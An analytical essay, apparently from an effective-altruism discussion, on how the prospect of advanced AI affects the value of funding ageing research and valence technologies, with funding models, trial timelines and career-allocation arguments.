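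The team's main reply is that many problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Medicine already has excellent treatments for HIV, but American cuts to health aid could cause an estimated 14 million deaths by 2030. The team suggests asking what kinds of obstacle a project faces (scientific, economic, legal or cultural), which of them AI is good at overcoming, and whether opponents will use AI as well. Meat companies will use AI to make factory farming more profitable, but no industry will use it to oppose malaria control. By this test, ageing looks more like malaria than factory farming, because the hardest obstacles to treating it are scientific and nobody is fighting to preserve it. AI is therefore more likely to make current ageing research unnecessary than current animal advocacy.

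The pessimistic version of this argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, which would make all other work irrelevant. The team pointed out that a nuclear war could do much the same, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. The two risks differ only in degree. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 for AI. If Ord's figure for AI is right, other work keeps about 90 per cent of its value. A 10 per cent reduction hardly matters for ageing research, where estimates of the value of a donation differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

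The remaining version of the argument is that AI will disrupt the world so unpredictably that altruists should save their money and plan again afterwards. The team replied that some knowledge will keep its value, such as whether chickens can suffer, and that a cause which stops work loses its experts. It also noted that unpredictability counts against AI safety work too, since current research may not apply to future systems. A 1951 prediction by Bertrand Russell shows why such forecasts call for caution. He wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or a single world government controlling all the major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered.

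Several commenters accepted most of this but thought it missed the main argument. One wrote that people usually favour AI because it is a big deal, which makes work on it matter more than other work, and that the team's analysis had left this claim out. Hayley Clatterbuck replied that the team had wanted a specific and manageable question. Clatterbuck also doubted that projects outside AI are "never undercut but always outweighed". AI can make some of them more valuable. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, for example, matter more once AI can supply the knowledge that would-be attackers lack.

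The commenter was right that outweighing is the stronger argument, at least for anyone who gives much weight to future generations. Even if other work is useful, it may not be the best use of the next year or dollar. Another commenter proposed a milder form of undercutting, in which AI removes 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other causes. The team agreed that AI could remove much of the value of many projects, but rejected applying a single discount to all of them. Longevity research and valence technologies need separate discounts because different things limit how fast AI could take them over.

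### Kokotajlo and Johnson on consciousness research

When the Qualia Research Institute asked effective altruists for money in 2021, the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo raised this objection. He thought AI would probably transform the world within a few decades. If that went badly, he argued, the institute's research would have made little difference or done harm. If it went well, other people would do the research later, or the same researchers would do it better with AI's help.

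In his wartime comparison, he also likened effective altruists to the few people in 1939 who knew that an atomic bomb might be possible. He thought it would have been silly for those people to work on defining war when they could have tried to stop the Axis powers from getting the bomb. He was 80 to 90 per cent confident that AI was the most important cause, and wanted advocates of other projects to explain how their work could come close to it in value.

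The analogy explains why someone with rare knowledge of a danger should act on it, but it gives less reason to expect a good result. Physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, but Germany never came close. People who worry about AI may have made a similar mistake if, as some critics believe, their worry helped create the leading AI companies.

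Michael Johnson, the institute's co-founder, replied that a superintelligence would be better than people at studying consciousness, but that the best futures might depend on people understanding consciousness, valence and human preferences before AI passes certain thresholds. The institute lists choosing an advanced AI's values as one use of its research.

Kokotajlo had once believed something similar. He feared that an AI with a mistaken theory of consciousness might kill everyone by uploading them to computers, thinking it was doing them a favour. He had since decided that researchers should make AI good at philosophy directly. He thought that people were unlikely to settle ancient questions in a decade or two and that there were many such questions, and he expected AI to learn how people reason rather than receive a list of answers. He preferred to make the world stable first and leave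 the hard philosophy to a long period of reflection afterwards. He granted that early work might reveal ways the order matters, but thought the institute would find them only as a side effect of its main research.

One reader of the exchange had turned down a doctoral place in consciousness and meditation for reasons close to Kokotajlo's. This is only one case of the argument for AI drawing someone away from a field close to valence technologies, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support premise 1. The reader still suspected that a society that understood more philosophy when it designed its AI would be more likely to design it well.

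Johnson's argument is most convincing for decisions that nobody can reverse. In another discussion, an effective altruist gave the example of sending out conscious machines that copy themselves. If people make such a choice before they know which systems can suffer, even an excellent theory of valence fifty years later may not help. But this justifies funding only research that could finish in time and that AI developers would use. The institute has not yet directly tested its own theory, so it is poorly placed to inform decisions that may be a few years away.

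### What AI has done for biology

AI has already removed some bottlenecks in biology. Working out the structure of one protein used to take a doctorate, and DeepMind's software now predicts a structure in about a minute. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a virtual drug company of 37,000 AI agents organised by researchers at Stanford University. The agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, which would have taken people years. They found that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in one type of cell, and working like an on-off switch, had been 48 per cent more likely to reach the market. Using only information from before January 2025, the agents also proposed a lung cancer treatment, and a drug company independently arrived at the same general approach several months later.

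The results in patients are less impressive so far. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people. That is more than the roughly $6.1 billion that went to ageing research worldwide in 2025.

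Drugs from AI companies do unusually well in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 per cent of them passed, well above the industry average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 40 per cent passed, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a larger advantage, with 45 per cent of AI companies' drugs advancing from Phase 2 against 29 per cent across the industry. Both comparisons rest on few drugs, and their Phase 2 figures differ more for ordinary drugs than for AI companies' drugs.

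Even on the favourable figures, most drug candidates would still fail. About 12 per cent now win approval. If the Phase 2 success rate rose from 29 to 45 per cent and nothing else changed, about 19 per cent would. This would be a great improvement for medicine, but each drug would still spend years in trials.

### Why ageing is slow to study

Even a perfect drug designed tomorrow would still have to go through human trials. The FDA's typical figures are several months for Phase 1, up to two years for Phase 2 and one to four years for Phase 3, or roughly two to seven years in total before the agency starts its review. For example, AI identified the target for the drug rentosertib and designed the molecule, according to its developer, but the Phase 3 trial that began in September 2026 will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029.

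Ageing is harder still, because the results that matter can take decades to appear. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* argues that ageing therefore differs from chatbots, which developers trained on billions of examples of human writing and could check within seconds. No similar collection of data describes ageing bodies in molecular detail, and a treatment's harms may not show for twenty years. The writer guesses that science has about 0.01 per cent of the data it would need.

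Commenters on that essay suggested ways around the problem. A superintelligence could run trillions of tests on tissue in miniature laboratories, make short-lived worms immortal, or simulate the body atom by atom. It might test repairs on people who had just died, since more than 20,000 people a year leave their bodies to science. One commenter expected biomedical advances to take a decade at most, even if slow experiments proved necessary. The essay's author found all this wildly speculative and expected the first patients to receive cancer-killing nanobots to die gruesomely.

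The commenters are right that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of, so any firm lower limit on how long the work would take could be wrong. But most of their suggestions are about finding a treatment. Showing that it is safe in millions of healthy people is a separate task, and the public may insist on evidence from people even if a superintelligence designed the treatment.

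Trials could become much shorter if computers could predict their results. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, correctly forecast the outcomes of five out of six trials. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is encouraging but proves little. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, complains that science has good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients, yet he would not be surprised if Phase 3 results became predictable within five years. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz thinks AI could make the next 10 to 15 years unusually important for the study of ageing, according to FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*.

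If AI will soon be good at designing treatments but can do little to shorten the wait for results, the most useful longevity research today is work that inevitably takes years. A study that follows people's health for ten years should start now, because even a superintelligence in 2036 could not collect blood samples from 2026. Trials of existing drugs, reliable biomarkers and rules that let companies test drugs against ageing would also help advanced AI work faster once it arrives. AI could much more easily replace today's searches for new molecules.

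### What intelligence can and cannot do for valence

Valence research has a large advantage over ageing research because it gets feedback quickly. A patient can report within minutes whether oxygen has stopped a cluster headache, and the main trials of suzetrigine measured pain over only 48 hours. An AI that proposed new settings for a brain stimulator could learn from each patient the same day. AI may therefore reduce the need for human work on painkillers and depression treatments sooner than for work on ageing, though new drugs would still need years of safety trials.

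The feedback consists mainly of what people say about their feelings, and those reports can be wrong. Children born without a sense of smell often behave as if they had one until somebody tests them. Johnson has argued that an intervention could in theory change an experience without changing what the person reports. A critic replied with a thought experiment about a helmet. When someone presses its button, Alice believes that the wearer's reports have stopped matching the wearer's feelings, Bob believes that they have just started to match, and the wearer insists that nothing has changed. No further report from the wearer could show whether Alice or Bob is right.

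A superintelligence would be far better than humans at matching people's reports of their feelings to brain activity, and that may be all a doctor needs. But it would have no obvious way to check the feelings themselves. This limits how far anyone could trust a valence meter for animals, which cannot describe their feelings, or for machines, which may have learned to imitate human descriptions.

People also disagree about what to do with such measurements, for example about how much more weight suffering deserves than happiness. Rethink Priorities suspects that moral disputes have lasted for millennia for reasons beyond a lack of intelligence. Even if a superintelligence persuaded everyone to agree, its answer could still be wrong.

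These limits justify little of the present research, because a bottleneck makes early work valuable only if starting early helps to clear it. Starting a ten-year health study now does help, because the study will finish sooner. But if nobody can check a feeling except through a report, today's researchers face the same barrier as a future AI, with fewer ways around it. The main reason to fund valence technologies now is therefore that people are in pain now. If a trial gets a better treatment to cluster headache patients in three years, it will, on most forecasts, help them before superintelligence could make the trial redundant.

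### A therapy that arrives five years early

An example shows how much of a project's value the prospect of advanced AI removes. Suppose extra research would make a therapy available five years sooner, and that AI would otherwise deliver an equally good one in 5, 15 or 40 years, with chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. If the therapy would arrive in year $t$ without the extra research and AI would deliver its own in year $A$, the number of years gained is

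$$\min(t, A) - \min(t-5, A)$$

The table applies this to therapies at different stages of development.

| When the therapy arrives | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 40 years | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 instead of year 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Year 13 instead of year 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Year 25 instead of year 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

Constantin's hypothetical therapy, which delays the diseases of ageing by ten years, would avert 176.8 million DALYs a year, so getting it five years early would avert 884 million if AI played no part. With these chances, the expected benefit falls to about 620 million for the therapy nearest to patients and 265 million for the most distant one. AI thus reduces the value of the nearest by 30 per cent and the most distant by 70 per cent, so even the most distant project retains substantial value.

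The chances matter as much as the therapy's stage. Someone convinced by Amodei's forecast might put them at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The expected gain would then fall to 2 years for the nearest therapy and half a year for the most distant, a tenth of what it would be without AI.

In this calculation, an early therapy adds the same number of years whether AI cures everyone or kills everyone, because the therapy helps only from its arrival until year $A$. Both possibilities in the objection therefore support the same discount, and applying a separate discount for each would count the same effect twice.

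If AI goes well, people whom an early longevity therapy keeps alive will also receive the cures AI develops, so saving them is worth more. The prospect of longevity escape velocity makes a bed net worth more for the same reason. A valence technology such as a painkiller does not gain this extra value unless it also saves lives. The prospect of advanced AI therefore favours keeping people alive over improving their lives, and near-term treatments over distant ones.

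### Whether the money would do more in biology

Some critics of AI development agree that ageing is an urgent problem but think companies should fund longevity research directly instead of building superintelligence. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* claims that redirecting the money now going into superintelligence would increase longevity funding at least a hundredfold and probably defeat ageing much sooner. A critic in another online discussion made the same argument, citing spending of $200 billion a year on AI and less than $10 billion on longevity, and added that biology carries almost no risk of extinction.

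Someone who thought superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone, and who wanted to slow it down, replied to that critic. This person still guessed that AI would defeat ageing much faster than direct spending would, because humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. The guess deserves some weight because the person making it had good reason to wish the opposite were true.

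The hundredfold figure is roughly right if longevity research means only specialised work on ageing. The $740 billion that four technology companies could spend in 2026 is about 120 times the $6.1 billion for that field, but only about seven times the $104 billion a year that went to all research on age-related disease around 2017. De Grey guesses that ten times the money would double the speed of one foundation's work. As a rough estimate, if that held for a whole field, a hundred times the money would make research four times as fast, so a cure a century away would take 25 years. Adding $740 billion to the broader total would not quite double the speed, and the cure would take about 53 years. On these assumptions, direct spending is faster only if AI would take longer than that, though it may still be better because it is so much safer.

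A middle course would be to build AI systems that specialise in biology and can do little else. Several people in these discussions prefer this, arguing that a tool for designing proteins does not also need to write books or arrange travel. Some of the AI used in drug discovery is already this specialised. But the Stanford experiment relied on agents that could read studies and plan research, so the safest tools may not produce the fastest progress.

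Altruists control very little of the money in dispute. Investors put hundreds of billions into AI because they expect to sell it, and would not give the same sum to biology. Altruists could redirect the $1.85 billion or so that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Moving all of it to specialised ageing research would raise that field's budget by 30 per cent and, by de Grey's rule, its speed by about 8 per cent, so a cure a century away would come in 92 years. AI companies would carry on with fewer people checking their work, so a donor who finds the critics' case for biology convincing may do better to campaign for slower AI development than to take money from AI safety.

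### Brain preservation

Advocates of brain preservation, a form of cryonics, propose it as a way to wait for safer AI without giving up on everyone who dies in the meantime. Doctors would use chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain. Advocates hope that long-term memories and personality lie mainly in the connections between nerve cells, which survive for a while after the heart stops, and that future medicine could repair the brain or copy its contents into a computer.

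One advocate and colleagues surveyed specialists about brain preservation. Neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40 per cent that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that such a patient could ever be revived. These are opinions about something nobody has done, and they assume good preservation, which is hard to arrange when people die suddenly or far from a suitable hospital. Researchers trying to read a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years, and success would be much better evidence than these opinions.

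If the doctors' figure were right, preservation could weaken the case for hurrying AI. Bringing a universal cure forward by a year would save about 60 million people. Preserving everyone who died in that year would save 15 million in expectation, without making AI more dangerous. Bostrom's timing model omits preservation, which would lengthen the delay that is best for people alive today. In practice, preservation would save far fewer people, because many would refuse the procedure and it is not yet cheap or widely available.

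Preservation would also be an alternative to longevity research as a way to help people last until better medicine arrives. A proven drug that gives someone ten more healthy years is better than a one-in-four chance of revival, but no drug has yet slowed ageing in people, and someone who is 85 today may die before the trials finish. If donors expect AI to cure ageing within a few decades, a modest sum spent testing whether preserved brains keep their memories could do more good than another search for anti-ageing molecules, which AI is likely to take over.

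## How to divide people and money among the causes

AI safety shouldn't necessarily get every dollar, even if the next dollar does the most good there. Returns diminish, so a dollar will eventually do more good elsewhere. How soon that happens depends on how fast returns fall and how much other people are already spending.

### The logarithmic model

A common assumption is that spending $x$ on a cause does $w\ln(x)$ units of good. The weight $w$ reflects how much the cause matters and how easy it is to make progress on it. Every doubling of spending then adds the same amount, about $0.7w$, and the next dollar adds $w/x$.

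Money is best split so that the next dollar would do equal good in every cause. Otherwise, a funder could do more good by moving a dollar from one cause to another. This means the ratio of weight to funding, $w/x$, must be the same for every cause, so each cause's share should be proportional to its weight. Suppose AI safety has a weight of 10, longevity research 2 and valence technologies 1. The weights add up to 13, so the best shares are 10/13, 2/13 and 1/13, or about 77, 15 and 8 per cent.

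Small mistakes in the shares make little difference. A split of 90, 7 and 3 per cent does as much good as the best split would with 7 per cent less money. An equal three-way split, however, wastes about a third of the budget.

The shares are what each cause should receive in total, so other people's spending can completely change how a donor should divide their money. The table shows how a donor should divide $13 million if others already fund AI safety but not longevity or valence.

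| Others' spending on AI safety | Donor's gift to AI safety | To longevity | To valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $26 million | $4 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| $65 million | Nothing | $8.7 million | $4.3 million |

In the last row, the donor gives nothing to AI safety even though it still has five times the weight of longevity research, which illustrates the opportunity cost argument.

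Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why returns to a research field might be roughly logarithmic. If a field has ten useful problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, each batch of ten solutions costs ten times as much as the one before. The pattern roughly holds even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, a fivefold increase in the work done cut the value of extra work to a quarter, while logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth.

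The formula can fail when a field is very new or nearly finished, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Valence technologies, narrowly defined, are a very young field, and the formula makes the first dollar in any field almost infinitely valuable. In longevity research, most of the value may lie in reaching escape velocity, so a budget far too small to reach it might achieve much less than the formula implies.

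### Diminishing returns and uncertain facts

Diminishing returns are a reason to split money among causes only for a donor who gives enough to lower those returns noticeably. A gift of $10,000 would increase this year's AI safety funding by one part in 185,000, so a small donor should normally give everything to the cause where an extra dollar does the most good. A person should normally choose one cause for their career too, partly because most skills take years to learn. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of AI safety funding, so it has to consider how each grant lowers the value of the next. A movement has to consider this effect when it allocates people as well as money.

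Uncertainty about facts gives philanthropists less reason to diversify than it gives investors. According to Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, philanthropists face nothing equivalent to bankruptcy, so they can take bigger risks to do the most expected good. For example, if AI safety is equally likely to have a weight of 20 or 0, its expected weight is 10, and the model still gives it 77 per cent.

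A rule of thumb that one effective altruist attributed to Kokotajlo divides resources among projects in proportion to each one's chance of turning out best, but this can go wrong. Suppose two projects have the same expected value at every level of funding, but one is ten times as likely to succeed and would do a tenth as much good if it did. If both are long shots, the rule gives about 91 per cent to the likelier one, although an equal split would do the most expected good.

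People may also diversify because they want to be sure of having made some difference. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues show in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this wish, combined with an aversion to risk, can lead a group to an outcome that is worse by its members' own standards. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1 per cent chance of saving 200. If they all play safe, they save 1,000 people, whereas if they all gamble, they save 2,000 on average and have a 97 per cent chance of saving at least 1,000.

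Uncertainty about the facts justifies spending some time and money on learning more. A large funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in whichever field starts to look better. A student can spend one summer in a laboratory and another in AI safety before specialising.

### Worldview diversification

Setting returns aside, the strongest argument for spreading money across causes is uncertainty about values. Coefficient Giving divides its resources among several "worldviews", sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. The current four concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving finds all four plausible and doubts that they can be compared on a common scale, so it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one. It admits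 that this doesn't maximise impact by any single standard, and that philosophers dispute the idea that such views can't be compared. It thinks smaller donors can reasonably stick to one area.

Longevity research fits most naturally under scientific progress. If a funder sets that budget separately, longevity research competes mainly with other science, and a larger AI safety budget need not reduce its funding. This weakens premise 1 for funders that actually keep the budgets separate.

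But separate budgets can waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that they lead a funder to value the same causes inconsistently from one year to the next. Suppose the last million dollars buys 10 units of AI safety or 5 units of longevity research this year, and 4 units of AI safety or 8 of longevity research next year. A funder that moved a million from longevity to AI safety this year and a million back next year would gain 6 units of AI safety and 3 of longevity research for the same money. The objection is sound even if nobody can compare the value of the two kinds of unit, because the change produces more of both.

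Broad budgets have a related problem. Clatterbuck notes that if a funder supports AI safety and work on other existential risks from one fixed budget, every extra dollar for AI is taken from work on dangers such as pandemics. The opportunity cost of AI safety would then be lost biosecurity work rather than lost research on ageing.

### Moral parliaments

Philosophers have proposed several ways for one person to act on conflicting moral views. The simplest is to follow the view that seems most likely to be true, but this ignores how much is at stake under the others. Another is to multiply what is at stake under each view by the probability that the view is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that a view with enormous stakes can then determine the decision even if it is very unlikely to be true.

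In the earlier comparison, the extinction project added a billion future lives and the ageing project saved 100,000 people. Someone who gave the impersonal view only a 1 per cent chance of being right, for example, would still count 10 million expected future lives, a hundred times the benefit of the ageing project. Multiplying by probabilities would therefore lead nearly everyone to choose the extinction project.

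Newberry and Ord prefer to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority can't ignore a minority under this rule, so both sides have a reason to compromise.

Suppose 60 delegates hold the person-affecting view and 40 hold the impersonal view. The extinction project saves 80,000 existing people instead of 100,000, so the person-affecting delegates lose only a fifth of the benefit if the parliament chooses it, while the impersonal delegates lose almost everything if it chooses the ageing project. The impersonal delegates should therefore be willing to give the others their support on another question in exchange for support on this one. One person could make a similar bargain by working in AI safety and donating to global health, since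 a salary is easier to divide between causes than a career.

Supporters of different causes could also lend each other money. Supporters of AI safety might ask for more now, while the most important decisions are close, and promise to repay longevity research later. But such a loan is unusually risky, because AI could cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to repay it, or cure ageing before longevity research gets the money back, and neither outcome would help people who die of old age in the meantime.

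Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that donors should often split money in proportion to how likely they think each moral view is to be right. They also show that a simple split can fail. A donor unsure whether it is better to have more births or fewer might give half to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. Giving the money to malaria nets would be better on both views, although it is not the best option on either.

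A donor may be torn between speeding AI up and slowing it down, so that their views cancel out. People who want to speed AI up often want it to cure diseases quickly, and many who want to slow it down also want cures but fear the risk. Longevity research or a trial for cluster headaches could therefore be a good compromise. It would be a poor one for someone who wants to make AI safer without changing its speed, because that person doesn't have opposing views to reconcile.

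Rethink Priorities put several of these ideas into practice in 2026 with a fund that divides donations among causes. Its model combines 14 worldviews and uses six methods to settle their disagreements. According to its *Methodology*, the model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a recipient's marginal value after each step. At the launch, 46 per cent went to animal welfare. The model cut the value of work outside AI by 40 per cent to allow for AI's effects. Rethink Priorities based that figure on judgement and informal conversations. Staff said that even a 90 per cent cut would not send much more to AI safety, because the worldviews also differ in how they treat risk.

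Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund paid out more than $700,000 in its first round. None of the recipients in the fund's model specialises in ageing or valence, so we can't tell from the result how those fields would compare. It does show that a fund can make a serious attempt to include many moral views without giving most of its money to AI safety.

### How far ahead AI would have to be

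The essay urging longtermists to work on AI argues against this kind of portfolio. It argues that no other cause is comparable, because nothing else could make the long-term future so much better or worse. Its author expects AI to stay far ahead of other causes despite diminishing returns, and in a discussion of the essay defended the claim that 95 per cent of longtermists should work on AI, assuming that returns would stay constant for the first few thousand people.

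In the logarithmic model, a cause of incomparable importance has a very large weight. If longevity and valence keep their weights of 2 and 1, AI safety needs a weight of 57 before it should get 95 per cent of all resources, and 297 before it should get 99 per cent. Such weights can easily follow from the impersonal view. If humanity survives for a million years, the imaginary extinction project does about 10,000 times as much good as the ageing project. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the future, it does about ten times as much. If AI safety's weight were ten times that of longevity, AI safety should get 87 per cent of resources.

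A donor choosing where to give the next dollar also has to consider each field's existing budget. The table assumes that AI safety receives $1.85 billion a year and shows how large its weight must be for the next dollar to do more good there than in the other field.

| What counts as the other field | Yearly spending | Weight AI safety needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public research on the biology of ageing | $400 million | 9 |
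| Public research plus private longevity biotechnology | $6.1 billion | 0.6 |
| The US National Institute of Mental Health | $2 billion | 0.9 |
| The Qualia Research Institute | $291,000 | 6,400 |

With a weight of 10, AI safety should get the next dollar in the first three rows. If all $6.1 billion counts as longevity research, this holds until AI safety funding reaches about $30 billion a year. If only public research counts, it holds until $2 billion, which AI safety funding has almost reached. The essay is therefore right about longevity research on the broader definition, even for people who give AI safety a far smaller weight than longtermists do.

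The last row supports valence technologies less strongly than it appears to, because it compares the weight of a whole field with the budget of one institute, and the formula is least reliable for very small fields. At most, it suggests that a small experimental grant for valence could be worthwhile even for someone who wants nearly everything to go to AI safety.

The essay's case is weakest in assuming constant returns. If returns are logarithmic instead, doubling the field from 1,100 people to 2,200 would halve the value of the next recruit. Critics also thought the essay too dismissive of other existential risks, since someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce the total risk more by doing that than by working on AI.

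### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill's 2025 proposal to widen the range of work on AI is another response to crowding within AI safety. His new causes include AI character, AI welfare and the concentration of power, and he wants effective altruists to keep their existing causes too. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected the idea that effective altruism is now a legacy project and that its members should focus only on AI safety. He thinks effective altruists are unusually well suited to strange, poorly defined problems that few others take seriously.

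AI character means the dispositions that developers give their AI systems, such as how a system responds when someone tries to seize power or asks for moral advice. MacAskill thinks these choices matter because millions of people already consult AI systems, and governments and armies may come to rely on them. Yet a handful of people at a few companies make most of these choices. In the model's terms, he is describing causes with a large $w$ and a small $x$.

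MacAskill agrees that altruists could be neglecting something important by concentrating on alignment, but he thinks the neglected work also concerns AI, rather than longevity or valence. His proposal is less vulnerable to the objection to premise 4 than longevity research is, because people have to decide what character an AI should have before they can safely leave such questions to it.

MacAskill's proposal could make it harder to recruit people to work on valence technologies, because research on AI welfare needs people who study consciousness and suffering, and so does the Qualia Research Institute. Alignment could also lose some of its best researchers. Some people in the field told MacAskill that colleagues who think about the whole problem contribute more than those who treat safety as a job, and his new causes would probably attract those who think about the whole problem.

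### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Two people who agree about every fact and value can still have good reasons to choose different causes. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit roughly as a person's chance of excelling in a particular job. The table gives invented figures for how much good three people would do in a year.

| | AI safety | Longevity research |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologist | 2 | 6 |
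| Computational biologist | 8 | 6 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 12 | 3 |

A laboratory biologist should work on longevity and an engineer on AI safety, even if both believe AI safety is the more important cause. The essay for longtermists argues that AI work needs so many kinds of people, including managers, writers and political organisers, that even most biologists should switch. That may be true of a biologist who is also a good organiser. But if an average recruit does five times as much good in AI safety as in longevity research, a biologist who is average at AI safety work and ten times better than average at longevity research should stay in longevity.

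Comparative advantage also depends on what other people can do. Suppose the computational biologist and the engineer are the only candidates for one post in AI safety and one in longevity research. The computational biologist would do 8 units of good in AI safety and 6 in longevity research. But if she takes the AI safety post, the engineer has to work on longevity, and together they do 11 units of good. If they swap posts, they do 18. She should therefore choose longevity research, even though she would do more good herself in AI safety.

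If there were two posts in AI safety, both people should take them and do 20 units of good. This is why 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends using comparative advantage when a community coordinates to fill a limited number of positions. Otherwise, it advises people to do whatever has the highest impact at the margin. Good posts in AI safety are limited at present, but people who can start organisations create new ones, so the advice to leave room for others applies less to them.

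*Comparative advantage in the talent market* extends the idea to people who disagree about causes. It argues that effective altruists should be willing to work on a cause they don't rank first, or even one they don't find convincing, if that is their comparative advantage within the movement. An engineer who cares most about ageing could work in AI safety while a biologist who worries most about AI works on ageing, and both causes would gain. This exchange requires trust, because a foundation can enforce a bargain between its own programmes but nobody can stop the biologist from moving to AI policy two years later. Such exchanges are safest when each person would be reasonably happy with the job even if the other one quit.
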